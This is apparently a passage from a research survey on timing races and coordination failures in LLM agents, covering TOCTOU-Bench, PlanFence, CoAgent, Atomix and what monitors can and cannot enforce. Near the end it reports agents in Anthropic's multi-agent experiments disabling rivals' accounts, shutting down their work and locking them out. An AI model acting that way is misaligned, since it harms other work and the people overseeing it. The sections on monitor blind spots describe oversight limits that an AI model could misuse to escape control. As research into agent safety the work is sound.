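An ordinary program usually acts a tiny fraction of a second after it checks. After a check, a language-model agent still has to generate its next action, and Jiang and colleagues say a single reasoning step takes 5 to 15 seconds.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, a 2025 study of 18 models, found that they often failed to account for how much real time had passed between messages when deciding whether to call a tool again. They sometimes relied on old results and sometimes repeated calls unnecessarily. The delay between getting a result and acting on it grows further when one agent writes a plan and another carries it out later.

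### TOCTOU-Bench

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first dedicated study of this problem in language-model agents. Lilienthal and Hong started from AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and kept the 66 that need at least two tool calls, which they named TOCTOU-Bench. Judging by hand, they found that in 56 of the 66 tasks, an early call reads something that a later call relies on staying the same.

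They report no changes to the data between the calls, so a "vulnerable" task is one in which a change could cause trouble. An agent that reads a calendar and then books a free hour would count as vulnerable even if nobody else uses the calendar.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures:

- *Prompt rewriting* rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
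- *State integrity monitoring* stops the agent before it completes a risky pair of calls. A language model decides in advance which pairs are risky, using only the tools' descriptions. The monitor recognised 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's model solutions and 14% of those that the agent planned itself.
- *Tool fusing* joins a risky pair into one tool, so that the model doesn't reason between the two calls. In the messaging tasks, it cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

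With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. This result is hard to interpret because 55 of the 66 plans (83%) were hand-labeled as vulnerable, and Lilienthal and Hong do not explain the difference. The 12% may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight of 66 is 12%. In that case, the number of detected tasks fell from about eight to five, and most of the vulnerable tasks were not counted.

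Tool fusing had the clearest effect. Lilienthal and Hong call the fused tools atomic, but another party could still act during the remaining 0.07 seconds unless the tool also locks the data. The model also can't review the result of the check before a fused tool acts, so fusing doesn't suit checks that require judgement.

### Browser agents

Web pages often change while an agent is computing its next action. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement can load over the article after the agent has chosen where to click, so the click opens the advertisement. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages that changed on a fixed schedule and on five real websites that changed on their own.

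Some changes moved or covered parts of the page, and others changed the information on it. In one case, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, but the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent looked at the page and before it clicked. In a third group, something such as a one-time password expired.

Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. The other three find a button through the page's code instead of its position on the screen, and they passed all five cases in which only the layout changed. They failed the other nine because finding the right button doesn't help if the price beside it has changed.

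Jiang and colleagues then tried to protect one of the seven agents. Adding a warning about page updates to its instructions made no measurable difference. A monitor that recorded changes to the page while the model was reasoning, and cancelled the action if it found any, prevented the failure in all ten runs of each of the 14 cases. It shortened the gap between checking the page and acting from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds, and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

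That perfect score measures failures avoided, not tasks completed. An agent that cancels its login because the password has expired avoids a failure but doesn't complete the task. The monitor also reacts to harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), which studies similar guards for agents that manage computing infrastructure, makes the same point in its title.

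To close the gap completely, Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept an action together with a precondition, such as a fingerprint of the relevant part of the page, and carry out the action only if the precondition still holds. The conditional deletion works the same way for storage.

### When memory is current but the plan is not

A plan that passes between agents can go out of date even if every agent has the latest information. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of a planner that uses version 3 of a customer's requirements to write a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels the order, which creates version 4, but nobody replaces the plan. A second agent, the executor, retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirements, follows the plan, and ships the cancelled order.

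The PlanFence system compares three versions of each input the plan depends on. Every input has one *owner*, the only agent that may change it.

| Version of the input | Symbol | Shipping example |
|---|---|---|
| The one the plan used | *F* | 3 |
| The one in the executor's memory | *C* | 4 |
| The owner's current one | *H* | 4 |

For every input, the executor's memory is current if *C* = *H*, and the plan's inputs are current if *F* = *H*. In the shipping example, only the memory is current. The reverse can happen when an executor that still remembers version 3 receives a plan that used version 4. PlanFence allows an action only if *F* = *C* = *H* for every input that the application's developer lists.

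The executor did not write the plan, so it has no memory of *F*. PlanFence therefore requires each stored record to carry the exact identifiers of the records behind it. Before an action, the check runs as follows:

1. Follow the links back from the plan until each branch reaches an input on the list. If the plan came from a review, and the review used version 3 of the requirements, this finds version 3.
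2. Block the action if a record is missing, or if two branches lead to different versions of the same input.
3. Ask all the owners for their current versions at the same time.
4. If anything differs, fetch the new content and let the agent replan once. A second mismatch blocks the action.

Like the deletion that depends on a version number, this check lets an agent act only if what the agent relies on has not changed. PlanFence extends the idea to information that a different agent read in an earlier session.

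### How PlanFence performed

Chen, Wang and Brinton first tested whether existing checks fail after a handoff because they lack a record of which versions the plan used. They replayed 30 recorded decisions in which the requirement changed after planning, using S-Bus, a validator that records what each session has read. When the same session planned and acted, S-Bus detected all 30 changes. When a second session inherited the plan and retrieved the new requirement, S-Bus detected none, because that session had never read the old version. Once the researchers gave S-Bus the versions the plan had used, it detected all 30. PlanFence recovered those versions itself and detected 29. In the remaining trial, part of the system timed out during start-up.

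The validator's logic was therefore adequate, but the validator lacked the plan's history. A monitor given only the executor's own calls would miss the shipping error for the same reason.

The researchers also ran 30 live workflows, each with five agents, covering reservations, order fulfilment and software deployment. In each workflow, they revised the requirement once between planning and action. The agents completed all 30 tasks with PlanFence, and also with a rival design that keeps the plans' histories in one shared store. An executor that refreshed its memory but did not check the plan took the wrong action every time.

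That last comparison was harsh because the executor refreshed its memory only after choosing its action. In a later experiment, the executor refreshed first and chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks. All 30 tasks still failed because a later auditor agent, working from the old requirement, undid the correct actions.

Agents sometimes notice an outdated plan without help. In 30 earlier workflows with no validation, 25 executors had both the new requirement and a plan based on the old one. Ten acted correctly, and 15 followed the plan and took the wrong action. The researchers defined this measure after looking at the runs, so the numbers are only suggestive, but other work is consistent with them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a new fact implicitly invalidates an old memory. The best model scored 55.2%, and models often retrieved the new fact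 without acting on it.

### What PlanFence leaves open

The owners may reply at different times, and one input can change while PlanFence waits to hear about another, so the replies do not form a snapshot of all the inputs at one moment. An input can also change after the last reply and before the action takes effect. When the researchers kept updating the requirement during the run, this happened to one of the 252 actions that PlanFence allowed, about 9 milliseconds after the owner's reply.

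The clean-up agents could still lose the data for this reason, if PlanFence checked both plans before either agent deleted anything.

Frequent changes can also stop the agents from making progress. With two relevant updates per second on average and a two-second delay for replanning, PlanFence and the shared-store design both blocked all 30 actions. Updates to unrelated data at the same rate caused no blocks. Blocking is the safe response, but a task that depends on data that changes often might never finish.

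PlanFence checks only the inputs on the developer's list, so it would miss a change to any input the developer forgot to list. It also can't check whether a plan is good. In a control test where no inputs changed, two of the 30 recorded decisions were still wrong.

### Whether agents notice timing risks while planning

A cautious agent might avoid some of these problems by planning around them. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 570 cases with simulated tools, covering nine kinds of risk. In one kind, a hostile user exploits a timing gap so that the agent acts on an outdated state. The agent passes only if it recognises the malicious intent and refuses, or stops before doing harm. Another language model judged the full record of each run. Its verdict matched that of two human annotators in 202 of 210 sampled runs on which the annotators agreed.

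On average, the models were safe in 31% of the timing cases. Scores ranged from 2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer GPT, Gemini and Claude models did much better than their predecessors. GPT-5 scored 37% and GPT-5.1 scored 87%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69%. But DeepSeek's score fell from 8% for V3.1 to 4% for V3.2. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

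A model can score well by recognising a hostile user, so a high score doesn't prove that it understands races. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 92% on all five kinds of risk that involved a hostile user. When the user was honest and the danger came from the order of the subtasks, it scored 62%, which was the highest of any model. The average was 29%. These cases are closer to the two-copies example, where nobody intends harm.

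### Tool calls that time out or half complete

So far, the agent's information was correct when the agent received it. A tool's reply can also be misleading from the start. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, study four such cases:

- The tool does its work, but the reply arrives too late and the agent sees a timeout.
- The tool does its work, but a check immediately afterwards still returns the old state.
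- The tool completes only part of its work and may still report success.
- The call fails because someone else has changed the data since the agent last read it.

An agent that retries a step after a timeout may carry it out twice. Suppose the plan has one step that sends a customer a welcome message. If the agent sends a second message, that message matches no step in the plan, so the run is not a refinement of the plan, even though the agent was only trying to complete an approved step.

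Mansoor and colleagues ran 300 simulated tasks with these faults. In half the runs, the agent retried without checking. In the other half, a wrapper around the tools read the actual state after an unclear reply. If the work was done, the wrapper reported success. If not, it retried with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeated request. If the state was still unclear, the wrapper waited and read it again.

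At the highest fault rates, the agents instructed to retry without checking duplicated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. With the wrapper, the figure was 20% on both. Because the first group was following an instruction not to check, the higher figures don't estimate how often an ordinary agent would duplicate actions.

The wrapper's check can be outdated too. If the system still shows the old state, the wrapper treats the call as failed and repeats it. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent such errors, which may account for some of the remaining duplicates.

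Measuring only task success would have hidden most of the problem. On an invoice-recording task at the highest fault rate, the agents that retried blindly succeeded in 96% of runs but duplicated an action in 76%. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) identifies a related weakness in several common agent benchmarks, which count an irreversible action as correct if it completes the task, even if the information that justified it later proves outdated.

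### How often a change falls in the gap

In most of these experiments, the researchers inserted the change or fault themselves. This is a good way to show that a change between the check and the action causes an error, and that a defence prevents it, because every agent faces the same conditions. It can't show how often such errors happen in real use, since the researchers decided how often the data would change.

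A simple model shows how much this matters. If relevant changes occur at random, at an average rate of *λ* per second, and the gap lasts *t* seconds, the chance of at least one change in the gap is

1 − *e*^(−*λt*)

| Average time between relevant changes | 10-second gap | 0.13-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.28% | 0.004% |
| One minute | 15% | 0.2% |

If an agent takes ten seconds to act on data that changes once an hour, the data would change during about 28 of every 10,000 actions. Not all of those changes would cause harm. If the data changed every minute, it would change during about one in every seven actions.

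There is little evidence about how often agents act on outdated checks in real use. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and found only two that focus on this problem, the studies behind TOCTOU-Bench and the browser tests. Results from the five real websites in the browser tests show that the problem arises without an attacker or an inserted change. But Jiang and colleagues chose those sites because they change, so the results don't indicate how common the problem is across the web.

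Rashidi also notes that researchers usually test defences against attacks they built themselves. When one group instead tested lists of forbidden commands from real software projects, between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The browser monitor might not get a perfect score in a similar test.

The model above also assumes that changes happen independently of when the agent acts. An attacker who controls a web page can schedule a change for the seconds after the agent checks the page. Parallel agents can also unintentionally change data just after another agent has checked it when a lead agent starts them together, as with the clean-up agents. This can happen even if others rarely change the data.

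## Experiments on agents working in parallel on shared state

When several agents work in parallel, one agent's ordinary actions can change something another agent has already checked. Researchers study this by running two or more agents on the same system and comparing the result with what happens when the agents run one at a time. They also test ways to get the one-at-a-time result without losing the speed of parallel work.

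### A repair that missed a test release

Lyu and colleagues recorded a clear case on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs services across a group of machines. For each service, Kubernetes keeps a *deployment*, a record of which software image (a packaged program) to run and how many copies. A faulty update had left several deployments with a bad image, and agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to prepare a *canary* for a service called geo by reading geo's current image and creating a new deployment with the same image. A canary is a test version that takes a small share of live traffic.

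| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the deployments | A finds three with the bad image, including geo |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | B gets the bad image |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary | A fourth deployment now has the bad image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three on its list | The canary keeps the bad image |

Both agents reported success. A's final check listed the canary, but A judged that it was not part of the incident. The canary had no running copies before the release, so nothing raised an alarm. The bad image would have received live traffic once the release began.

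Running the agents one at a time cannot produce this result. If A goes first, B copies the repaired image. If B goes first, A finds four bad deployments and repairs them all. In the actual run, A made its list before B added the canary, so A would have to come before B in any equivalent serial order. But B read geo's image before A repaired it, so B would also have to come before A. The same contradiction arises when the clean-up agents lose the data.

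Rechecking each fact just before acting on it, as PlanFence does, might not have helped. When B created the canary, geo still had the bad image, and when A repaired the three deployments, all three still needed the fix. But A's belief that its list was complete was out of date. A guard would have had to check for new deployments as well as for changes to the listed ones.

### Why separate writes do not prevent it

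*Write partitioning* gives each agent its own set of objects to change, so someone has to know in advance which objects each agent will need. The cluster agents already wrote to separate objects, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. The problem came from what they read, which partitioning does not restrict.

Having agents write to separate entries stops them from overwriting each other's work. In a small test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same entry at once, and some of the work disappeared without warning in all 20 trials. But agents with separate entries can still break a rule that covers them jointly. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Each transfer is within the limit when the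 software checks it, but if both go through, the team has spent 11. A person's approval can also go out of date if other transfers use up the budget while that person is deciding.

Storing the shared data in a database doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Databases offer several *isolation levels*, which differ in how well they protect parallel transactions from one another. *TOKI* (2026) tested PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with two writers that both read the same two rows and then each changed a different one. At the two weaker levels, "read committed" and "repeatable read", both changes went through every time and broke a rule that the two rows together had to satisfy. Only the "serializable" level prevented this, by cancelling one writer's transaction. An overseer therefore needs to know which isolation level the database uses.

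### Separate copies that agents merge later

Another remedy, *fork and merge*, gives each agent its own copy of everything and combines the copies at the end. Programmers already work this way, and it can help agents too. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites results from CAID, a coding system in which each agent works in its own copy of the repository and the system checks the changes when it merges them. CAID scored 63.3%, compared with 57.2% for a single agent. When parallel agents shared one copy, they scored 55.5%, slightly worse than the single agent on those tasks.

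A merge tool such as Git compares lines of text, so it can combine changes that don't work together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that stores prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, a quick-access copy of recent prices, and changes the existing update function to clear the old price from it. Another agent, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once. The merge succeeds, but the new function doesn't clear the cache. If a price drops from 100 to 80 through that function, customers may still see 100.

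To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues ran the same tests on each change alone and on the merged code, and counted the tests that failed only after merging. They began with 417 pairs of related changes from the history of Django, a large open-source project. Agents redid both changes in each pair separately, and merging caused a new failure in one of 834 runs. The researchers then built 36 tasks in which one agent's change altered Django code that the other agent had to use. The merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs, although the text usually merged without conflicts.

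Neither figure measures how often this happens to parallel agents in real work. Developers had reviewed the historical changes and probably already made them compatible, whereas the researchers designed the other tasks to conflict. An earlier version of their grading found many more failures in the historical pairs. It tested each change only on its own task, so it counted faults that a change already had as merge failures.

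The biggest limit of fork and merge is that many systems can't be copied. Lyu and colleagues give live clusters and production databases as examples. A coding agent can work in a private copy of a repository, but an agent repairing a cluster has to work on the broken cluster itself.

### Two-phase locking and optimistic concurrency control

Databases have two classic ways of making parallel transactions serializable. One is *two-phase locking*, in which a transaction takes a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing it. Several transactions can hold shared locks on the same item at once, but an exclusive lock prevents any other transaction from holding a lock on it. Each transaction acquires all its locks before releasing any. The result is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time, in the order in which they acquired their last locks. In the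 version that Lyu and colleagues tested, agents kept all their locks until they had finished.

With two-phase locking, the clean-up agents can block each other. A takes a shared lock on copy 2 to check it, and B takes one on copy 1. A then needs an exclusive lock on copy 1 to delete it, but B's shared lock prevents this, and A's shared lock blocks B from deleting copy 2. The system has to cancel one agent and undo its work. That agent starts again, finds the other copy gone, and deletes nothing. The data survives, but the agents have effectively run one after the other.

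*Optimistic concurrency control* lets every transaction run without locks. The system records what each transaction reads and keeps its writes in a private buffer. When a transaction finishes, the system checks whether another transaction has changed any of the data it read. If not, the system applies the writes. Otherwise, it discards them and restarts the transaction. Here, both clean-up agents would prepare their deletions, the first to finish would delete its copy, and the other would fail the check.

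Both methods assume that transactions are short and take little work to repeat, which isn't true of language-model agents. These agents also read many items, each of which must be locked or could make the final check fail. Optimistic control also assumes that writes can wait in a buffer, but an agent repairing a cluster has to see the effect of each change before it can choose the next one.

### How CoAgent works

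Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, relies on an ability that ordinary database transactions lack. A language model can judge whether someone else's change affects its task, and can then redo only the affected part. CoAgent therefore lets agents run freely and tells them about conflicts. It gives every agent a rank at launch, and the final result should match running the agents in order of rank. All their tool calls pass through CoAgent, which applies three rules:

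- **Reads.** An agent sees the changes of agents that rank before it, but not of agents that rank after it.
- **Notices.** If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the later-ranked agent gets a notice before its next action. It then decides whether its work needs repair.
- **Undoing.** If two agents' writes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later-ranked agent's write, applies the other, and then reapplies the first. Some writes simply replace whatever was there, and for those CoAgent can skip an overdue write that the newer one would have replaced anyway.

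The ranks are necessary because without them the agents might respond to each other's notices forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8, agent A must set *x* to half of *y*, and agent B must set *y* to half of *x*. A sets *x* to 4, and B, after receiving a notice of the change, sets *y* to 2. If A also received a notice, it would set *x* to 1, and B would have to respond again. With A ranked first, notices go only from A to B, so the agents stop with *x* at 4 and *y* at 2, the same result as running A and then B.

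A deletion can destroy the information needed to reverse it, so each tool has a first stage that saves whatever the undo operation will need. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of its structure and contents. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, have no undo operation. CoAgent does not run these until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

On the cluster task, A ranked first. When A repaired geo, B received a notice with the new image, read geo again, and changed the canary to match. B kept the rest of its work. It finished this repair 6.4 seconds after A's change. Under optimistic control, B had to discard and repeat its work, which took about 29 seconds.

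### Results on ten workloads

Lyu and colleagues tested five methods on ten pairs of tasks, running each pair ten times per method. Half of the pairs came from a set of simulated office tasks and half from cluster repairs. The original tasks never conflicted, so the researchers wrote a conflicting second task for each. A trial passed if its final state matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

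| Method | Average speed relative to serial | Time on the cluster task | Cluster task correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 s | No |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Yes |

Uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. The two classic methods, locking and optimistic control, raised that sharply but lost the benefit of parallel work. Under locking, agents blocked each other 0.81 times per trial on average, and each time one of them had to start again. Optimistic control cancelled an agent's work 0.95 times per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as the serial runs. Compared with the serial runs, CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens and had a pass rate about five percentage points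 lower.

Every pair was designed to conflict, so the 13% doesn't estimate how often uncoordinated agents succeed in practice. The comparison between methods is more informative because all five faced the same conflicts, but it involved only two agents at a time and one inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. With more agents, each change could set off more notices, and CoAgent's advantage might shrink.

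Locking may also suit some agents better than these results suggest. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends a design in which an agent has to get its lock before it reads anything. If it can't, the system drops the operation before the model spends time on it. This makes sense when wasting model time is worse than missing a contribution, such as when many agents add ideas to a shared document, but it doesn't suit a repair that has to be done.

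### What CoAgent's guarantee depends on

Lyu and colleagues prove that the final state matches the serial order if agents always respond correctly to notices. In five of the 100 trials with CoAgent, the agent misjudged whether a notice mattered to its task. With so few trials, the true rate for such tasks could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. If the chance of a mistake is 5% for each conflict and mistakes are independent, a run with 20 conflicts has a 64% chance of at least one mistake. Stronger models would probably do better, as Lyu and colleagues expect, but the researchers did not test any on these workloads.

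Xia and colleagues tested a similar notice on their constructed Django tasks. Before starting work, the agent received a short, accurate message about the other change. This prevented the failure in 82% of runs, and in 93% of the runs where the two changes merged cleanly. The conditions were favourable, because the other change was already complete and the message left nothing out. A notice about unfinished work might be less useful.

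CoAgent's guarantee covers peer agents with their own tasks. Lyu and colleagues explicitly exclude subagents started by a parent agent, which is the usual arrangement when a lead agent divides up an approved plan. This matters partly because the lead may have checked something before any subagent began. If it found both copies of the dataset and told a different subagent to delete each one, the data would be lost even if the subagents ran one at a time, in any order.

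Researchers have proposed ways to handle conflicts between subagents, but there is little evidence about how well they work. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests that the program directing the subagents should record what each one reads and writes, and detect conflicts before the subagents' results take effect. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes isolating subagents differently depending on whether they work independently, build something together, or compete to find the best answer. Its system outperformed other agents on standard benchmarks, but that doesn't show that it prevents conflicts between subagents.

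CoAgent also has to track every read and write. It can't do this for an agent that types arbitrary commands, so it has a separate agent build tools that each declare what they read and change. On 71 cluster tasks, agents with these tools solved 63 and agents with a command line solved 45. All 12 tools that made changes had a working undo operation. Tracking is harder in other settings, and Lyu and colleagues note that S-Bus could not detect 74% of reads in one coding workload.

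Some relevant facts may lie outside the tracked system. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that orders supplies after reading a vendor's certificate. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent is still reasoning, the database can record the order serializably even though the order is no longer justified.

### Invariants that must hold at every moment

The guarantee applies only once every agent has stopped making changes and dealt with its notices. The clean-up agents show what can happen before then. Suppose A ranks first. If A deletes copy 1 before B deletes anything, B gets a notice and can leave copy 2 alone.

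If B deletes copy 2 first, the company can be left without a live copy for a while. B ranks after A, so A isn't supposed to see that deletion. Even if A checks again just before acting, CoAgent may answer from a saved version of the storage in which copy 2 still exists. A then deletes copy 1, which empties the storage. B receives a notice and should restore copy 2 from the backup that its deletion tool made, which gives the right final state for "A, then B". The temporary loss can happen even when B finishes both of its calls before A starts, which was one of the two safe orders without coordination.

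A brief gap may be harmless if nobody needs the data during it, but it is serious if a program tries to read the dataset or the system crashes before B restores it. Someone could register deletion as an action with no undo operation, so that CoAgent delays B's deletion until A has finished. But B would still have to notice that copy 1 is gone and decide not to delete copy 2. If it deleted copy 2 anyway, the loss would be permanent. A conditional deletion by the storage service avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

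### Delaying actions that cannot be undone

Atomix also decides when an agent's actions become final, but it applies fixed rules instead of asking the agent to judge conflicts. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. Atomix treats the four actions as one transaction. It makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them later, but holds the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue. The transaction then goes through these steps:

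1. The program directing the agents *seals* the transaction, after which the agent can't add any more reads or actions to it.
2. Atomix waits until all earlier transactions that use the same resources have finished.
3. It checks whether anything the agent read has changed.
4. If nothing has changed, Atomix commits the transaction and sends the email. Otherwise, it cancels the bookings, discards the email and tries again.

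To test isolation, Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents work on the same customer order. Some tried to cancel it while others tried to change the address. With no control, the agents broke the rules for the order about five times per run. Locking the order separately for each call made almost no difference, because an agent released the lock between reading the order and changing it. With Atomix, the agents broke no rules in 100 runs. Holding a lock for the whole task also prevented every violation, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average, and 45 milliseconds even when they worked on different orders. Agents using Atomix had no such waits, although that measure doesn't count the time they spend repeating work after an outdated read.

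These tests used a scripted pause in place of a model's response time. When a real model, GPT-4o mini, chose what to do after the read and before the write, uncoordinated groups of eight agents averaged seven violations per run, and Atomix again had none.

Another experiment tested whether emails went out from tasks that later failed or that the system cancelled. Each method had 500 chances to send such an email wrongly:

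| Method | Emails sent wrongly |
|---|---|
| No control | 500 |
| Undoing earlier actions after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Atomix also sent all 500 emails it should have sent. Two other methods matched its score when the developers wrote special code for the email tool. The gain therefore came mainly from holding each email until the outcome was certain, which several designs can do.

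Holding an action can also protect an invariant at every moment. If a developer labels deletion as reversible, Atomix lets both clean-up agents delete their copies and later restores one, so for a time no copy exists, as with CoAgent. If the developer labels it as irreversible, Atomix holds both deletions. When the first takes effect, the other agent's check becomes outdated, and Atomix cancels that agent's deletion before it happens. At least one copy then always exists, regardless of either agent's judgement, as long as every deletion passes through Atomix.

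The protection depends on accurate labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately listed too few of the resources a tool used, agents broke the rules 66 times in 200 trials. When they mislabeled irreversible actions, 17 of 200 were wrongly carried out. Listing too many resources caused no violations, but it makes agents wait or repeat work unnecessarily. A developer who is unsure should therefore list more resources and label doubtful actions as irreversible.

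An agent can't see the result of an action that Atomix is still holding, so delaying actions works best for those at the end of a task. A transaction with two irreversible actions can also stop halfway. If an email goes out and the payment after it keeps failing, Atomix can only record what happened. Preventing this would require the email and payment services to support a joint commit.

### Coordination in large groups of agents

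CoAgent and Atomix manage conflicts between a few agents with clearly defined tasks. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic measured how well larger groups coordinate on their own. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted *pull requests*, which are requests to merge a change into the main version of the code.

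The share of pull requests that the agents merged fell as the groups grew, most steeply for the oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and merged most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

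These figures measure coordination, not safety. The Django experiments showed that changes can merge cleanly and still fail together. The agents also came up with a form of write partitioning themselves by keeping to separate files, and it has the same weakness when one agent's code relies on another's.

Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, all the agents started at once, and 18 of 30 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents competed to run jobs on a system with limited capacity. Some sent 30 requests a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million requests it received. A risk estimate that treats agents' actions as independent could therefore be far too low.

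Ordering the agents' actions cannot help when their tasks are incompatible. Anthropic assigned three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. At most one can end up with the version it was told to produce, whatever order they work in. CoAgent's proof excludes such cases by assuming that each agent can succeed in any serial order. An overseer would have to find the conflict by comparing the agents' instructions before they start.

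In these experiments, the agents usually assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent had locked the others out before they agreed to stop, so agents could still do harm in a run that ended peacefully.

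## Experiments on checking the plan, each call and the combined result

CoAgent and Atomix manage conflicts while agents work, but an overseer still has to decide what to inspect and when. Researchers have tested checks on a plan before the run, on each tool call, and on everything a task is about to change. Each check shows the overseer different information, so each can catch different failures.

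### Five points at which an overseer can check

| Point of checking | What the overseer can see | Failures the overseer can find |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | The intended steps and their conditions | A missing check, or a step that is unsafe on its own |
| The decision to run parts in parallel | Which agents start together, and what each may read or change | Conflicts between the agents' tasks or permissions |
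| Each call | The tool, its arguments and sometimes the earlier calls | A forbidden call, or a departure from the plan |
| The combined effects before commit | Every change and message the task has prepared | Harm from several calls that look acceptable individually |
| The record afterwards | The completed calls and the final state | Damage that someone can repair, and its cause |

Earlier checks can prevent more harm, while later ones have more evidence to go on. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe the limits of each check formally. Let *H* be the full history of a run and π(*H*) the part of it that a given check can see. If a harmful history *H* and an acceptable history *H′* look the same, so that

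π(*H*) = π(*H′*),

then the check cannot reliably decide whether to let the action through. A more capable model making the same check would face the same problem, because it would have the same information.

Few studies have examined the decision to run parts of a plan in parallel. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, systematically reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety in language-model agents. They counted 15 studies that check before a run, eight during it and six afterwards. Only two verify systems with several agents, and both treat the system as a single thread of steps. An overseer could use summary information to look for conflicts before starting the agents, but someone would first have to write the summaries.

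### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of a running system and can only halt the run. The answer is that every such rule is a safety property. The argument has three parts:

1. The monitor sees one run, so the rule must judge each run separately.
2. The monitor can't see the future, and the run might stop at any moment. If the steps so far break the rule, the monitor must reject them, even if later steps would have repaired the problem.
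3. If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up in a finite part of one run. Schneider notes that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one makes no material difference. The result therefore also applies to monitors that block one call and let the agent continue.

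Such a monitor can't enforce "the clean-up eventually finishes", because that is not a safety property. It also can't directly enforce secrecy in the earlier example, where emails were sent in the order of a confidential ranking, because secrecy depends on comparing runs and the monitor observes only one run. It could instead enforce a stricter rule that emails be sent in alphabetical order. Schneider points out that a stricter rule also stops some harmless runs, and that the strictest rule would stop every run.

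A theorem prover can sometimes do more than a monitor, because it analyses all the runs a program could produce. This is one reason to check the plan even when a monitor will check each call.

Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider classifies "nobody waits longer than a fixed time for this resource" as a safety property, since a violation is visible as soon as the time runs out. But a monitor can't keep the time from running out by halting an agent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor that reviews the clean-up agents' calls can at best observe a deletion by the storage service's own expiry rule.

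Even an enforceable rule can fail if the monitor covers too little of the system. One of Schneider's example rules forbids sending a message after reading a file. To enforce it, a monitor only needs to record whether a read has happened. But one agent could read the file and pass its contents to another agent, which sends them out. If each agent has its own monitor, neither monitor observes both the read and the message, so neither intervenes.

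### A monitor that watches one clean-up agent

The same thing happens in the two-copies example. Suppose a monitor sees only agent A's calls and their results.

| Order of the calls | What A's monitor sees | What remains |
|---|---|---|
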